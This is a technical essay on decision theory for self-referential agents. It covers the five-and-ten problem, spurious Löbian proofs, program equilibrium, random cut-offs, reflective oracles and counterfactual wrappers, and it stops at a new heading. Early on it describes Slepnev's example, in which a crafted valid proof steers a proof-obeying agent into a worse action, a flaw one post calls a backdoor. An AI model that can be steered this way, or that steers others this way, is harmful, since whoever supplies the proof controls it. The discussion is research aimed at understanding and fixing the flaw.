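Slepnev constructed an agent that does not search for proofs at all. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, the agent receives a proof from another program and only checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides in some other way. The actions are 1 and 2, and action 1 pays 5 while action 2 pays 10:

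```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 1:
        return 5
    return 10

def A(P):
    for a in [1, 2]:
        for u in [5, 10]:
            if proves(P, T(a, u)):
                return a
    return some_other_decision()
```

Here T(a, u) is the sentence that U pays u if A(Q()) = a, and at most u if A(Q()) has any other value.

Slepnev first tried to have the proof P make claims about A(P), but this fails because no proof can contain its own full text. The program Q avoids this problem because the proof can mention Q() by name, and Q's text is short even if the proof it returns is long.

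Let X be the sentence T(1, 5), which puts the payoff at 5 for action 1 and at no more than 5 for the alternative. Q searches through all proofs and returns the first proof of X. Quining lets Q's code contain X while X mentions Q. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, and A verifies it and returns 1. The payoff is then 5, so the claim about action 1 is true and the claim about the alternative is vacuously true. So if X is provable, X is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem X is provable, and A takes the worse action.

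The problem is which valid proof Q looks for, since A checks the proof correctly and Q never returns an invalid one. Slepnev concludes that an agent cannot safely rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because such arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions. The LessWrong post *pitfalls with proofs* describes the same weakness as a backdoor, because anyone who can supply the right proof can control an agent that always obeys proofs about what it will do.

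Slepnev wrote Q to mislead the agent, but he also shows how a harmless design could produce the same result. Suppose that U performs a long calculation before it returns 10. A proof that action 2 yields 10 has to follow the calculation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length, because it shows that A does not take action 2 and so doesn't need to include the calculation.

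A programmer might reasonably have the agent look first at actions that are likely to have short proofs. In the modified world, this search order leads the agent to the spurious proof. If the long calculation instead ended with U returning 0, action 1 would be the better choice, and the agent might choose it because of the same spurious proof. So checking that an agent made the right choice does not rule out spurious reasoning.

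### Search length and bounded proofs

Line 4 of the derivation has a gap. □P means that P has a proof of some length, whereas A finds only proofs of at most N characters. To be exact, line 4 has to refer to proofs within this limit, and Löb's original theorem doesn't cover that case.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Let p(k) be a sentence about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on the length of proofs. Suppose the system proves, in a single proof that covers every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he explains that Pavel Pudlák had already studied similar statements about bounded proofs. Pudlák's results did not quite apply, because the agents Critch wanted to analyse often refer to the length of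 the proofs about them.

The theorem requires f(k) to grow fast enough. Critch measures proofs in characters, writes numbers in binary and allows abbreviations. Once the system has a general proof that covers every k, the proof for a particular k only has to add the number k, which takes about log k characters (30 for a billion). The argument also refers to encoded proofs, which may be longer than the originals. If encoding lengthens a proof by at most a constant factor, which Critch considers realistic for practical theorem provers, f(k) only has to grow faster than any constant multiple of log k.

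In the five-and-ten problem, k is the search length N, p(N) is the sentence P for an agent with that search length, and f(N) is N. N grows much faster than log N, so the condition holds, and the system proves P for every N above some threshold. By the table of true sentences, P is true only if A returns 5, and A returns 5 only after finding a proof. So every agent of this kind with a large enough search length takes the $5.

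The theorem also applies to agents we want to succeed. In Critch's main example, two programs play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. His FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. With a long enough search, two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, although each seems to be waiting for the other and one would expect both searches to fail. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked about this case got the answer wrong or gave an invalid argument for it.

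Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare this agent, under the name DUPOC, with three others. All four results assume a sufficiently large limit on the length of proofs:

| Agent | What it tries to prove | Action if it finds a proof | Action otherwise | Result against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | the opponent cooperates | cooperate | defect | both cooperate |
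| CUPOD | the opponent defects | defect | cooperate | both defect |
| CIMCIC | if the agent cooperates, so does the opponent | cooperate | defect | both cooperate |
| DIMCID | if the agent cooperates, the opponent defects | defect | cooperate | both defect |

In each row, the agents take the action that their code links to a proof rather than the fallback. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues had noticed this in their own version of FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, and the rule for when the agent acts determines which one occurs.

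DIMCID most closely resembles the five-and-ten agent, because it also acts on a conditional about an action it will not take. When DIMCID plays a copy of itself, a short proof that both defect can be extended in a few lines to a proof that if one cooperates, the other defects. Each copy then defects to avoid exploitation. But since both run the same code, a version that cooperated would have met a cooperating copy. The conditional is true only because both copies defect, and by acting on it they lose the gains from cooperation.

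### Search order

A stops only when it finds a proof that 5 is better and ignores any proof that 10 is better, so the order of its search makes no difference. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this is slightly unfair, since A takes 5 when it finds a proof and 10 only as a fallback. They also consider an agent that treats both actions alike, taking whichever is better according to the first proof it finds.

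If such an agent checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because S(5, 10) follows at once from U's code. But Demski and Garrabrant argue that the result changes if one replaces U with a program that computes the same function in a way that is harder to predict. As in Slepnev's example, the honest proof gets longer, while the spurious one barely does. Because the agent acts on the first proof it finds, the order of the search can determine which sentences about its action are true. abramdemski comments that people who build theorem provers usually think of the set of theorems as fixed and of the search as only a way of exploring it.

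In comments under the same post, Eigil Rischel and Gurkenglas explained why, for the original agent, the argument does not work equally well for 10. If it did, one could prove both that A returns 5 and that A returns 10. A returns 5 if it finds a proof that 5 is better, and returns 10 only if it fails to find one. Suppose the system proves that 10 is better. If the system were inconsistent, it could also prove that 5 is better, and A would return 5. To rule this out, the system would have to prove its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So the system cannot derive A() = 10 from the existence of a proof that 10 is better.

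The LessWrong post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises a similar objection to the derivation itself. Line 4 requires A not just to have a proof of P available, but to find it before any proof that would make A stop and take 10. The post argues that A cannot prove in general that this will happen. It considers the result uninteresting if A searches only for a proof of P, because the programmer has then in effect told A to take 5.

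The objection does not affect Demski and Garrabrant's first agent, which stops only when it finds a proof of a sentence that favours 5, whether or not that sentence is P. The objection is serious for the agent that treats both actions alike, since Demski and Garrabrant describe how that agent would find the spurious proof first but do not derive this result. The objection does not apply to Slepnev's example, because Q looks only for proofs of X, but this restriction also means the example shows less about ordinary proof searches. Critch and colleagues note that the proof of the bounded theorem does not use the order in which an agent examines proofs, but each of their agents also looks for only one sentence.

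No one would run these agents as written, because a search through all strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Practical theorem provers use rules of thumb to decide what to try first. Critch and colleagues point out that the search could end almost immediately if the program tried the right proof first. An efficient prover therefore may not protect an agent from spurious proofs, and may find them sooner.

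### Uncertainty about the world or the hardware

Uncertainty about the world does not by itself remove the problem. A real agent is never certain what world it is in or whether its hardware works, and according to Demski and Garrabrant, people often suggest that this uncertainty solves it. Suppose the agent gives 95% probability to the five-and-ten world and 5% to a world in which neither action pays anything. It looks for proofs about expected payoffs, such as "if A() = 5 the expected payoff is 4.75, and if A() = 10 it is 0". If it finds a proof of this sentence, it takes 5. The claim about 5 is then correct and the claim about 10 is vacuously true, so the derivation works as before. The agent is uncertain about the world but not about its own code, and its code returns 5 in both worlds.

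If the agent is uncertain about its hardware, taking 10 can be possible even if its code returns 5. It can then assign taking 10 a payoff without dividing by zero or reasoning from a contradiction. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agent is then evaluating what happens when its hardware fails, which is usually not what it wants to know. The agent who took $1 because only a cosmic ray would have made her take $100 went wrong in the same way. The method happens to give the right answer in the plain five-and-ten world, where an accidental 10 would still pay 10.

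The argument also works without certainty about the agent's action. Critch and colleagues describe a random version of DUPOC, which cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If two copies search far enough for a proof, they both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 99.8% if q is 99.9%. One could write an agent that takes the $5 with probability 99.9% if it proves that it will do so with at least that probability. By the same argument, it would take the $5 with probability 99.9%.

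Randomness can help an agent that compares payoffs. Suppose the agent always takes the other action with a small probability ε, a case Gurkenglas worked out in the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post. If the agent proved that 5 pays 5 and 10 pays 0, it would take 5 with probability 1 − ε. According to the proof, its expected payoff should be 5 − 5ε, but it would actually be 5 + 5ε, because the agent would sometimes take the 10. The proof's existence would therefore not make its conclusion true, and Löb's theorem would not apply.

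Garrabrant replied that this is exploration, not uncertainty, because the agent actually takes 10 sometimes. If it only assigned a probability to taking 10 while its code always returned 5, that probability would be unjustified. *pitfalls with proofs* also accepts that an agent can block the argument by treating a proof of its action as only 99.9% reliable, but calls the adjustment ad hoc. It quotes Demski's complaint that such an agent would make worse decisions if it improved its reasoning by following logic more closely.

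Garrabrant also gave an example where randomness in the agent's own act is not enough to avoid the problem. The agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they take different bills, much as in the matching world. Let p be the probability that the agent takes 10. The agent can prove that the twins act alike, which makes its expected payoff 5 + 5p. It can also prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes 5, which makes its expected payoff 5 − 5p. If it takes 5 whenever its proofs conflict, both twins take 5, which makes the second proof's conclusion true. The agent ignores proofs about its own act because there is always a chance that it will do otherwise, but it does not ignore proofs about its twin.

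Gurkenglas answered that the twin must also have a probability ε of taking the other bill. The agent can then prove only that the two match with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε², so the argument fails. This repair, like the all-calls override, therefore depends on finding every place where the agent's code runs. Garrabrant added that if the random choice is private and affects nothing else in the world, conditioning on it amounts to changing the act from outside. The agent then has what it needs to follow causal decision theory. It will take the $10 here but both boxes in the prediction world, as the single-call agent does.

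## Making nested self-simulation stop

An agent that runs its own code can finish if it sometimes answers without doing so. In the simplest design, the agent returns a default action with a small probability e. Otherwise it runs itself once and returns the best reply to the result:

```
def random_cutoff(world, default, e):
    if random() < e:
        return default
    prediction = random_cutoff(world, default, e)
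    return recommend(world, prediction)
```

Here `random()` returns a new number between 0 and 1 on each call, and `recommend` is the function that compares actions under a single-call override. An inner run executes the same code as the outer run and has no counter tracking its depth. The chain still ends because each run makes its own draw, and eventually one run returns the default.

Let L be the expected number of runs in the chain, including the outer one. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − e another chain of the same expected length follows. So L = 1 + (1 − e)L, which gives L = 1/e. With e = 0.01, the agent needs 100 runs on average. A chain has no maximum length, and about one in 150 has more than 500 runs.

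The last run in the chain returns the default, and every run above it applies `recommend` once. A chain with t inner runs therefore gives the same answer as an agent with a fixed depth limit of t. A random cut-off is equivalent to choosing the depth limit at random, where depth t has probability e(1 − e)^t.

In the matching world, a depth-limited agent returns its default at every depth, so the random cut-off always returns the default too, whatever e is. In the mismatch world, a depth-limited agent returns its default at even depths and the other number at odd depths. The probability of an even depth is

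e + e(1 − e)² + e(1 − e)⁴ + ... = e / (1 − (1 − e)²) = 1/(2 − e),

or about 0.5025 for e = 0.01. The two calls to A in the world program make separate draws, so they return different numbers with probability 2 × 0.5025 × 0.4975, which is just under one half. The agent earns about 5 on average.

Only a random program can earn anything in the mismatch world. A program that returns 5 with probability q earns 20q(1 − q) on average, which peaks at 5 when q = 1/2. The random cut-off comes very close to this maximum, but only because its answers happen to alternate with depth. Every run that compares the two actions still wrongly forecasts 10. If the predictor could copy the agent's random draws, the two calls would always match and the agent would earn 0.

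In the prediction world, the best reply is always "both boxes". With "one box" as the default, the agent takes one box only when its outer run stops at once, which happens 1% of the time. The predictor's run does the same, so box B is full 1% of the time and the agent earns 10,000 + 990 = 10,990 on average. The improvement over 1,000 comes entirely from the runs in which the agent doesn't deliberate. With a smaller e, it would deliberate more and earn less.

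### Programs that run each other

Game theorists use random cut-offs for programs that face other people's programs as well as copies of themselves. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the source code of the other programs and chooses an action. The usual solution concept is *program equilibrium*, a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only her own. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which tests language models in such games, uses this definition.

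Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 with a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. However, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that if someone writes the same program slightly differently, the two versions defect against each other.

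Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaced the comparison of texts with a run. His program cooperates with probability e. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result:

```
def grounded_fair_bot(opponent):
    if random() < e:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(grounded_fair_bot)
```

When two copies meet, the last run in the chain cooperates by default and every run above it copies that, so both always cooperate. The default also spreads upwards in the matching world, but here the programmer chose it for its effect.

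The program also differs from the agents considered so far because it copies the inner run instead of looking for the best reply to it. In the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to either move is to defect, so an agent that used `recommend` would defect, as it takes both boxes in the prediction world. Copying works because it gives the other player a reason to cooperate. In the version that Oesterheld described to Filan (2026), in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, each player either takes $1 for herself or gives $3 to the other. If the other program cooperates with probability c, then Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)c, and the other player expects

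(1 − c) + 3(e + (1 − e)c) = 1 + 3e + (2 − 3e)c.

With e = 0.01, her expected payoff is 1.03 if she always defects and 3 if she always cooperates. Her program can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The default corresponds to the first round, and each level of nesting adds another round. He shows that other strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move can be turned into programs in the same way, and that the programs keep the strategies' properties.

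The method can be slow. In the interview, Filan calls the long chain of simulations between two copies wasteful, since they return the default however long the chain is. The FairBot that searches for proofs needs only enough time to find one. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the situation, draw the depth directly, and skip the simulations. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld also shows that his program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that submitting them is an equilibrium.

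Oesterheld's program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn $1 more. Exploiting such an opponent safely would require checking whether it would cooperate even with a defector. Filan suggests running the opponent and overwriting the place in memory where it stores the result of simulating the program it faces, though he calls this hacky and doubts that it is the right test. Oesterheld replies that the question has a clearer meaning if programs can run each other but not read each other's code. One could then use an all-calls override inside the opponent, replacing every call it makes to Oesterheld's program with a fixed action.

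### More than one inner run

Responding to only one run limits what a program can do. A program with two opponents may need to run both, and an agent estimating its own probability of taking 10 may need to run itself many times. But if each run starts two others with probability 1 − e, it starts 2 − 2e new runs on average, so for small e, runs start faster than they stop.

A run finishes if it stops at once, which has probability e, or if both runs it starts finish. The probability s that it ever finishes therefore satisfies s = e + (1 − e)s². For e below 1/2, the relevant solution is s = e/(1 − e), so with e = 0.01 the program returns an answer only about 1% of the time. An answer is certain only if e is at least 1/2, and then at least half of all runs ignore the opponents.

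Cooper and colleagues solve this by changing where the randomness comes from. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers as part of its input and counts how many come before the first one below e. If this count, T, is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with between 1 and T numbers removed from the front. Each inner run therefore finds a smaller T, so the nesting cannot go deeper than T levels.

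The programs finish with probability 1, but for small e their expected running time is infinite because the number of runs grows exponentially with T. Most of these runs are duplicates, since n players produce only n different runs at each level. A program that stores and reuses results can therefore finish in a finite expected time, which grows only as a power of 1/e.

If all players receive the same list, programs of this kind can achieve almost all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can. They can achieve any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold her down to. Results like this are called folk theorems.

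Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared list of random numbers, no simulation-based programs can achieve the full folk theorem. In one of their examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate, while a pirate who tries to run off can get 14. A pirate can decide whether to defect by looking at a random number so far down the list that it is the same in every nested run. If she defects with probability 3/4, each of the others has a one in four chance of seeing her cooperate in every simulation. The others also cannot coordinate their punishment. She gets more than 10 on average, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium of these programs. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes are possible without shared randomness.

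Even a full folk theorem leaves a player unsure which outcome to expect, because it shows that a great many outcomes are stable, including some barely better than punishment. The equilibria of the original game also remain equilibria. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) assumes that players may submit programs that ignore their input and always take the same action. Replacing each action in an equilibrium of the original game with such a program gives a program equilibrium, so two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

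### A simulation that both players watch

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, build the random cut-off into a device that both players watch. Before the players choose, the device simulates them both in the same situation and shows them the result.

If the device simulates the players only once, and the simulated players have no such device, the device does not help the players cooperate. Players who have just watched a simulation know that they are real and that nothing they do now can change what their opponent has seen. So in the prisoner's dilemma both defect, as they would without the device.

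Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated players the device too. Each time someone tries to use it, it has a small chance, say 1%, of failing, and the players must then act immediately. When it works, the players see all the nested simulations below them before they choose. A simulated player sees exactly what a real player could see, so she cannot tell whether she is real. Only the real players' actions determine the payoffs.

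This interaction is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly without end. The reason lies in the weights. The real players see exactly t simulations with probability 0.01 × 0.99^t, so if u(t) is a player's payoff when she acts after t simulations, her expected payoff is

the sum over all t of 0.01 × 0.99^t × u(t).

If a game repeats forever and a payoff loses 1% of its value with each round of delay, the total payoff has the same weights, apart from the constant factor 0.01. The players who see no simulation correspond to the first round.

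Cooperation is therefore possible for the same reason as in repeated games. Suppose that both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection, and then always defect. With the $1 and $3 payoffs, a player who defects whenever she sees no simulation gains only if she is real, which happens with probability 0.01 and earns her $4. Otherwise, the real players have seen her defect and both get $1. Her average is $0.04 + $0.99 = $1.03, compared with $3 for cooperating.

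Other folk theorems for repeated games also carry over, so their unattractive equilibria do too. Kovarik and colleagues mention one in which a player must let the other exploit her whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. They also show that a device with a limited simulation budget corresponds to a game repeated a limited number of times. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, players have no reason to cooperate in that round, therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. A cut-off that players can foresee therefore doesn't support cooperation the way a random one can.

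Kovarik and colleagues stress that their result does not depend on which side one takes on Newcomb's problem. A player cooperates because her opponent might observe her action, not because their choices are correlated. The same reasoning applies to the prediction world if A does not know which of the two calls it is in. In the `prediction` call, returning "one box" adds 1,000,000 to the payoff, and in the `act` call, it lowers the payoff by 1,000. If the two calls are equally likely, "one box" is better by 499,500 on average, even if the agent treats the other call as fixed. The single-call override recommends both boxes because it assumes that the agent is in the `act` call.

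But the same doubt does not help an agent that expects to take 5 in the matching world. Whichever call it is in, it expects the other call to return 5, so changing to 10 earns 0.

### Reflective oracles

With a random cut-off, the agent responds to a single sample of its own behaviour. If it could find out its probability of taking each action, it could choose the best reply to that probability instead. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical device that provides this information. In computability theory, an oracle is a device that answers a certain kind of question in one step, whether or not any program could work out the answer.

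A reflective oracle takes a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a number p between 0 and 1, and answers whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may flip coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and always answers no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of saying yes. Its answers are independent, even when the same question is repeated.

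The oracle is possible because it can answer randomly at ties. Consider a program M that asks the oracle whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, making 1 − x equal 0. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, making 1 − x equal 1. Both cases are contradictions, so x must be 1/2, which is a tie, and the oracle may answer at random. If the oracle had to give the same answer at every tie, no value of x would be consistent.

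The same reasoning applies to larger sets of questions. As the oracle's probabilities change gradually, so do the probabilities with which the programs return 1. The oracle's answer would jump from no to yes at p, but random answers at the tie fill the gap, so some set of oracle probabilities always satisfies the rule. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists for all questions at once. They also show how to construct the oracle's answers for a finite set of programs that ask a bounded number of questions, all about one another. They turn each question into a player in a game, add players whose payoffs force them to copy the originals, and read the answers off a Nash equilibrium of that game. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and every finite game has one if players may randomise.

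An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, needs only one question. Let E be a program that runs the agent's model of the world with each action imposed in turn and returns 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2,

where the payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If action 1 is better, this probability is above 1/2 on average, and if action 0 is better, it is below. The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with a probability greater than 1/2 and takes the action that corresponds to the answer. This is a single-call override, and Fallenstein and colleagues present it as an implementation of causal decision theory. The other copies of the agent in the model consult the oracle and finish immediately, so the regress never starts.

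### Consistent answers and good answers

Let p be the agent's probability of taking 10. In the mismatch world, taking 10 is worth 10(1 − p), because it yields 10 only if the prediction is 5, and taking 5 is worth 10p. If p were above 1/2, taking 5 would be better, so p would have to be 0. If p were below 1/2, taking 10 would be better, so p would have to be 1. The only consistent value is therefore p = 1/2, which makes each action worth 5. With payoffs divided by 10, E returns 1 with probability 1 − p, so the agent's question in this world is the same as that of the contrary program M. The agent's forecast is correct here, unlike the random cut-off's forecast of 10.

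In the matching world, taking 10 is worth 10p and taking 5 is worth 5(1 − p). These are equal at p = 1/3, so there are three consistent values of p. The agent may always take 5, always take 10, or take 10 with probability 1/3, in which case either action is worth 10/3:

| World | Consistent probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0 for "one box" | 1,000 |
| Matching | 0 for 10 | 5 |
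| Matching | 1/3 for 10 | 10/3 |
| Matching | 1 for 10 | 10 |
| Mismatch | 1/2 for 10 | 5 |

In the matching world, the mixed answer is the worst possible policy. An agent that takes 10 with probability p earns 10p² + 5(1 − p)² on average, which is lowest at p = 1/3. In the mismatch world, p = 1/2 gives the highest average payoff. The agent is indifferent between its actions in both cases, so indifference does not distinguish the best policy from the worst.

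The oracle need not choose the best consistent answer either. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents with a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. Two agents with identical code could therefore earn different amounts in the matching world, 10 with a good oracle and 10/3 with a bad one, and neither could find a mistake in its calculations. A programmer can change a depth-limited agent's default in its code, but here the choice lies in the oracle.

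One can try to build the choice between consistent outcomes into the agent. Consider a program for the prisoner's dilemma that uses an oracle to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. When two copies play each other, every probability is consistent. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. If two copies of NicerBot cooperated with any probability below 1, each would have to be slightly more likely to cooperate than the other, which is impossible, so the only consistent outcome is that both always cooperate.

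However, NicerBot is not a best response to itself. If it cooperates with a probability 0.01 higher than its opponent's, an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time still receives full cooperation. With the $1 and $3 payoffs, that opponent earns $3.01 on average instead of $3.

A small push does not work for an agent that looks for the best reply. Suppose an oracle agent in the matching world takes 10 with probability 0.01 regardless of the oracle's answer. If the oracle always answers 5, then 10 is worth 0.1 and 5 is worth 4.95, so the oracle's answer is consistent and the agent still takes 5 almost every time. To rule this out, the probability of the push has to be greater than 1/3. NicerBot needs only a small push because it moves up from whatever probability it finds, while the best reply to a low probability of 10 is to take 5.

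No program can replace the full oracle. Suppose that some program always finished and gave a reflective oracle's answers. Its answers about deterministic programs that return 0 or 1 would be certain, so they wouldn't depend on its random draws. One could therefore search for a series of draws with which it finishes and always use that series. The resulting deterministic procedure would always finish and correctly state the output of every deterministic program that returns 0 or 1, which the argument about the program `contrary` rules out. Giving the players a halting oracle, which can tell whether any ordinary program finishes, does not help either because, as Fallenstein and colleagues point out, it doesn't answer questions about other programs that use the oracle.

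Small cases remain computable, as the table shows, and the construction for finite sets of questions works with any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria. But the algorithm has to return one equilibrium, and in the matching world it could return any of the three.

### When the agent can outcompute its predictor

In the prediction world, the predictor runs the agent's code. Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. She understands how the agent makes decisions and how much it can compute, but she does not simulate it in detail. The agent can simulate her in full. Slepnev formalized the problem, now known as "agent simulates predictor", in *Example decision theory problem* (2011).

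The agent needs no cut-off here, because the predictor never runs it to the end. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns whether box B is full. Taking both boxes adds 1,000 either way, so it takes both. The predictor can therefore work out the agent's choice without knowing the simulation's result. She leaves box B empty, and the agent earns 1,000. If the agent had too little time to run the predictor, and she could see that it would take one box, it would earn 1,000,000.

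The all-calls override does not solve this problem, because the predictor's program contains no call to A to replace. Her prediction depends on A's output because she reasons about A's code, but the agent that has already computed the prediction treats it as a fixed number. The outcome is also a fixed point, because the agent's forecast of 1,000 and the prediction are both correct.

When both sides search for proofs, the outcome depends on their axioms as well as their computing power. If the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that everything the predictor's axioms prove is true, the agent can prove that the prediction will match its act, and it takes one box. If the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent has the longer search, the agent cannot prove that the predictor is reliable. It can find out what she predicts only by following her program to the end, and it then takes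 both boxes. More computing power therefore need not hurt the agent, but it does when the agent uses it to find the prediction before establishing how the prediction depends on its own choice.

The predictor fills box B if she can tell that the agent will take only that box, regardless of how the agent reaches that choice. An agent with unlimited computing power could meet this condition by not using the simulated result. This answers the objection that the problem is unfair because it punishes the agent for how it thinks.

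The same difficulty arises in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which a human and a powerful predicting agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both receive nothing. The human knows that the agent will predict her, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply.

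Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is stable, meaning neither player could gain by changing only her own number. The difference in computing power determines which of these pairs is played. The player who cannot predict has the advantage, because the agent adjusts its number to hers and she does not adjust hers in return.

An agent that always wrote 5, even after foreseeing a 9, would remove the human's reason for writing 9. A human who knew this would write 5 too, and both would get $5. But if she didn't know or didn't believe it, she would write 9 and both would get nothing.

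## Passing the override down to the simulated agent

A single-call override goes wrong because the inner run still executes the agent's original code. A programmer can avoid this by giving the agent program a parameter that holds the program to run whenever it simulates itself. A caller who passes in an altered version then alters the inner runs too.

### Open recursion

Object-oriented programming languages work this way. *Forwarding and Delegation*, a chapter of course notes on building a small language of this kind, explains the device with a seller and a broker. The seller calculates a price by multiplying a basic amount by a unit. The broker leaves all of this to the seller but wants to double prices by changing the unit from 1 to 2. With a single product, the example looks like this in Python:

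```
def seller(self, message):
    if message == "price":
        return 100 * self(self, "unit")
    if message == "unit":
        return 1

def broker(self, message):
    if message == "unit":
        return 2
    return seller(self, message)
```

The call `broker(broker, "price")` returns 200. The broker has no price of its own, so it passes the request to the seller along with `self`, which is still the broker. When the seller's code looks up the unit, it calls the broker and gets 2. If the broker's last line were `return seller(seller, message)`, the seller's code would call the seller instead, and the result would be 100. The notes use "delegation" for the version that returns 200 and "forwarding" for the version that returns 100.

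The computer scientist Benjamin Pierce called the feature "open recursion" in a 2002 textbook. In the definition that *Open Recursion* (2006) reproduces, `self` is late-bound, so a function can call one written later. *What is "Open Recursion"?* (2013) explains that "recursion" means only that the functions can refer to one another, even if they never call each other in a loop, and "open" means that a later programmer can replace one function and the others will use the replacement.

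The two versions differ in when they apply the override. Let G be a function that takes a program to use as `self` and returns the resulting behaviour. An agent that runs itself is a fixed point of G, because G returns the agent's own behaviour when `self` is that agent. A single-call override takes the fixed point of G and then changes one output, whereas open recursion changes G and then takes the fixed point of the changed function. *A Denotational Semantics of Inheritance and its Correctness* (Cook and Palsberg, 1990) analyses inheritance between objects in these terms and concludes that inheritance applies to any recursive definition, not only to objects. *Towards Verification of a Denotational Semantics of Inheritance* (Mosses, 2024) checks that paper's four main lemmas with a proof assistant, a program that verifies proofs.

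If an agent faces only one decision and an override forces it to return 10 before the fixed point is taken, G becomes a constant function whose only fixed point is to return 10.

### The wrapper in the five-and-ten problem

The LessWrong post whose two-choice game resembles the matching world applies this device to agents that search for proofs. The agent takes two inputs, a program to treat as itself and a label for the decision it faces. A function called CounterfactuallyDoing then builds an altered agent:

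```
def counterfactually_doing(prior_agent, overridden, choice):
    def new_agent(self, situation):
        if situation == overridden:
            return choice
        return prior_agent(new_agent, situation)
    return new_agent
```

The altered agent returns the imposed choice in the labelled situation. In any other situation it runs the earlier agent and gives it `new_agent` as its `self`. The world program also takes the agent as a parameter, so the five-and-ten world and its agent become:

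```
def U(agent):
    return agent(agent, "bill")

def A(self, situation):
    c5 = counterfactually_doing(self, situation, 5)
    c10 = counterfactually_doing(self, situation, 10)
    for proof in proofs_up_to(N):
        for x in [0, 5, 10]:
            for y in [0, 5, 10]:
                if x > y and proves(proof, R(c5, x, c10, y)):
                    return 5
    return 10
```

Here R(c5, x, c10, y) is the sentence "U(c5) = x and U(c10) = y". When U runs A, A builds the two altered agents, c5 and c10. U(c5) runs c5, which immediately returns 5, and U(c10) runs c10, which immediately returns 10, so neither run reaches A's search. The only true sentence of this form therefore has x = 5 and y = 10. Since a sound system proves nothing false, A never finds a proof with x greater than y. It returns 10 however long it searches, whereas the original agent switched to 5 once its search was long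 enough.

Löb's theorem applied to the original agent because a proof that 10 pays 0 made the agent take 5, which made the claim about 10 vacuously true. A proof that U(c10) = 0 would still make the new agent take 5, but the agent's choice has no effect on U(c10), which runs a program that always returns 10. The system can refute U(c10) = 0 by tracing U(c10) for a few steps. Because the agent's choice doesn't affect U(c10), Slepnev's supplier of proofs can no longer make an otherwise false comparison true by getting the agent to act on it.

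A has to insert the program it received as `self` into the sentence before it starts the search, much as a quine fills the gap in its template. If A searched for a fixed sentence containing its own name, it would evaluate the wrong agent whenever `self` was an altered version of A.

The post also uses the wrapper to avoid a mistake that involves no proofs. A professor considers slashing the tyres of his own car. He knows that he is sensible, so he reasons that if he did it, he must have had an excellent reason, such as badly needing an excuse to miss an appointment. This makes the act look attractive. Imposing the act on a copy of the professor gives no information about his reasons, so he can predict that if he slashed his tyres today, he would need new ones.

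### Two choices and the end of the regress

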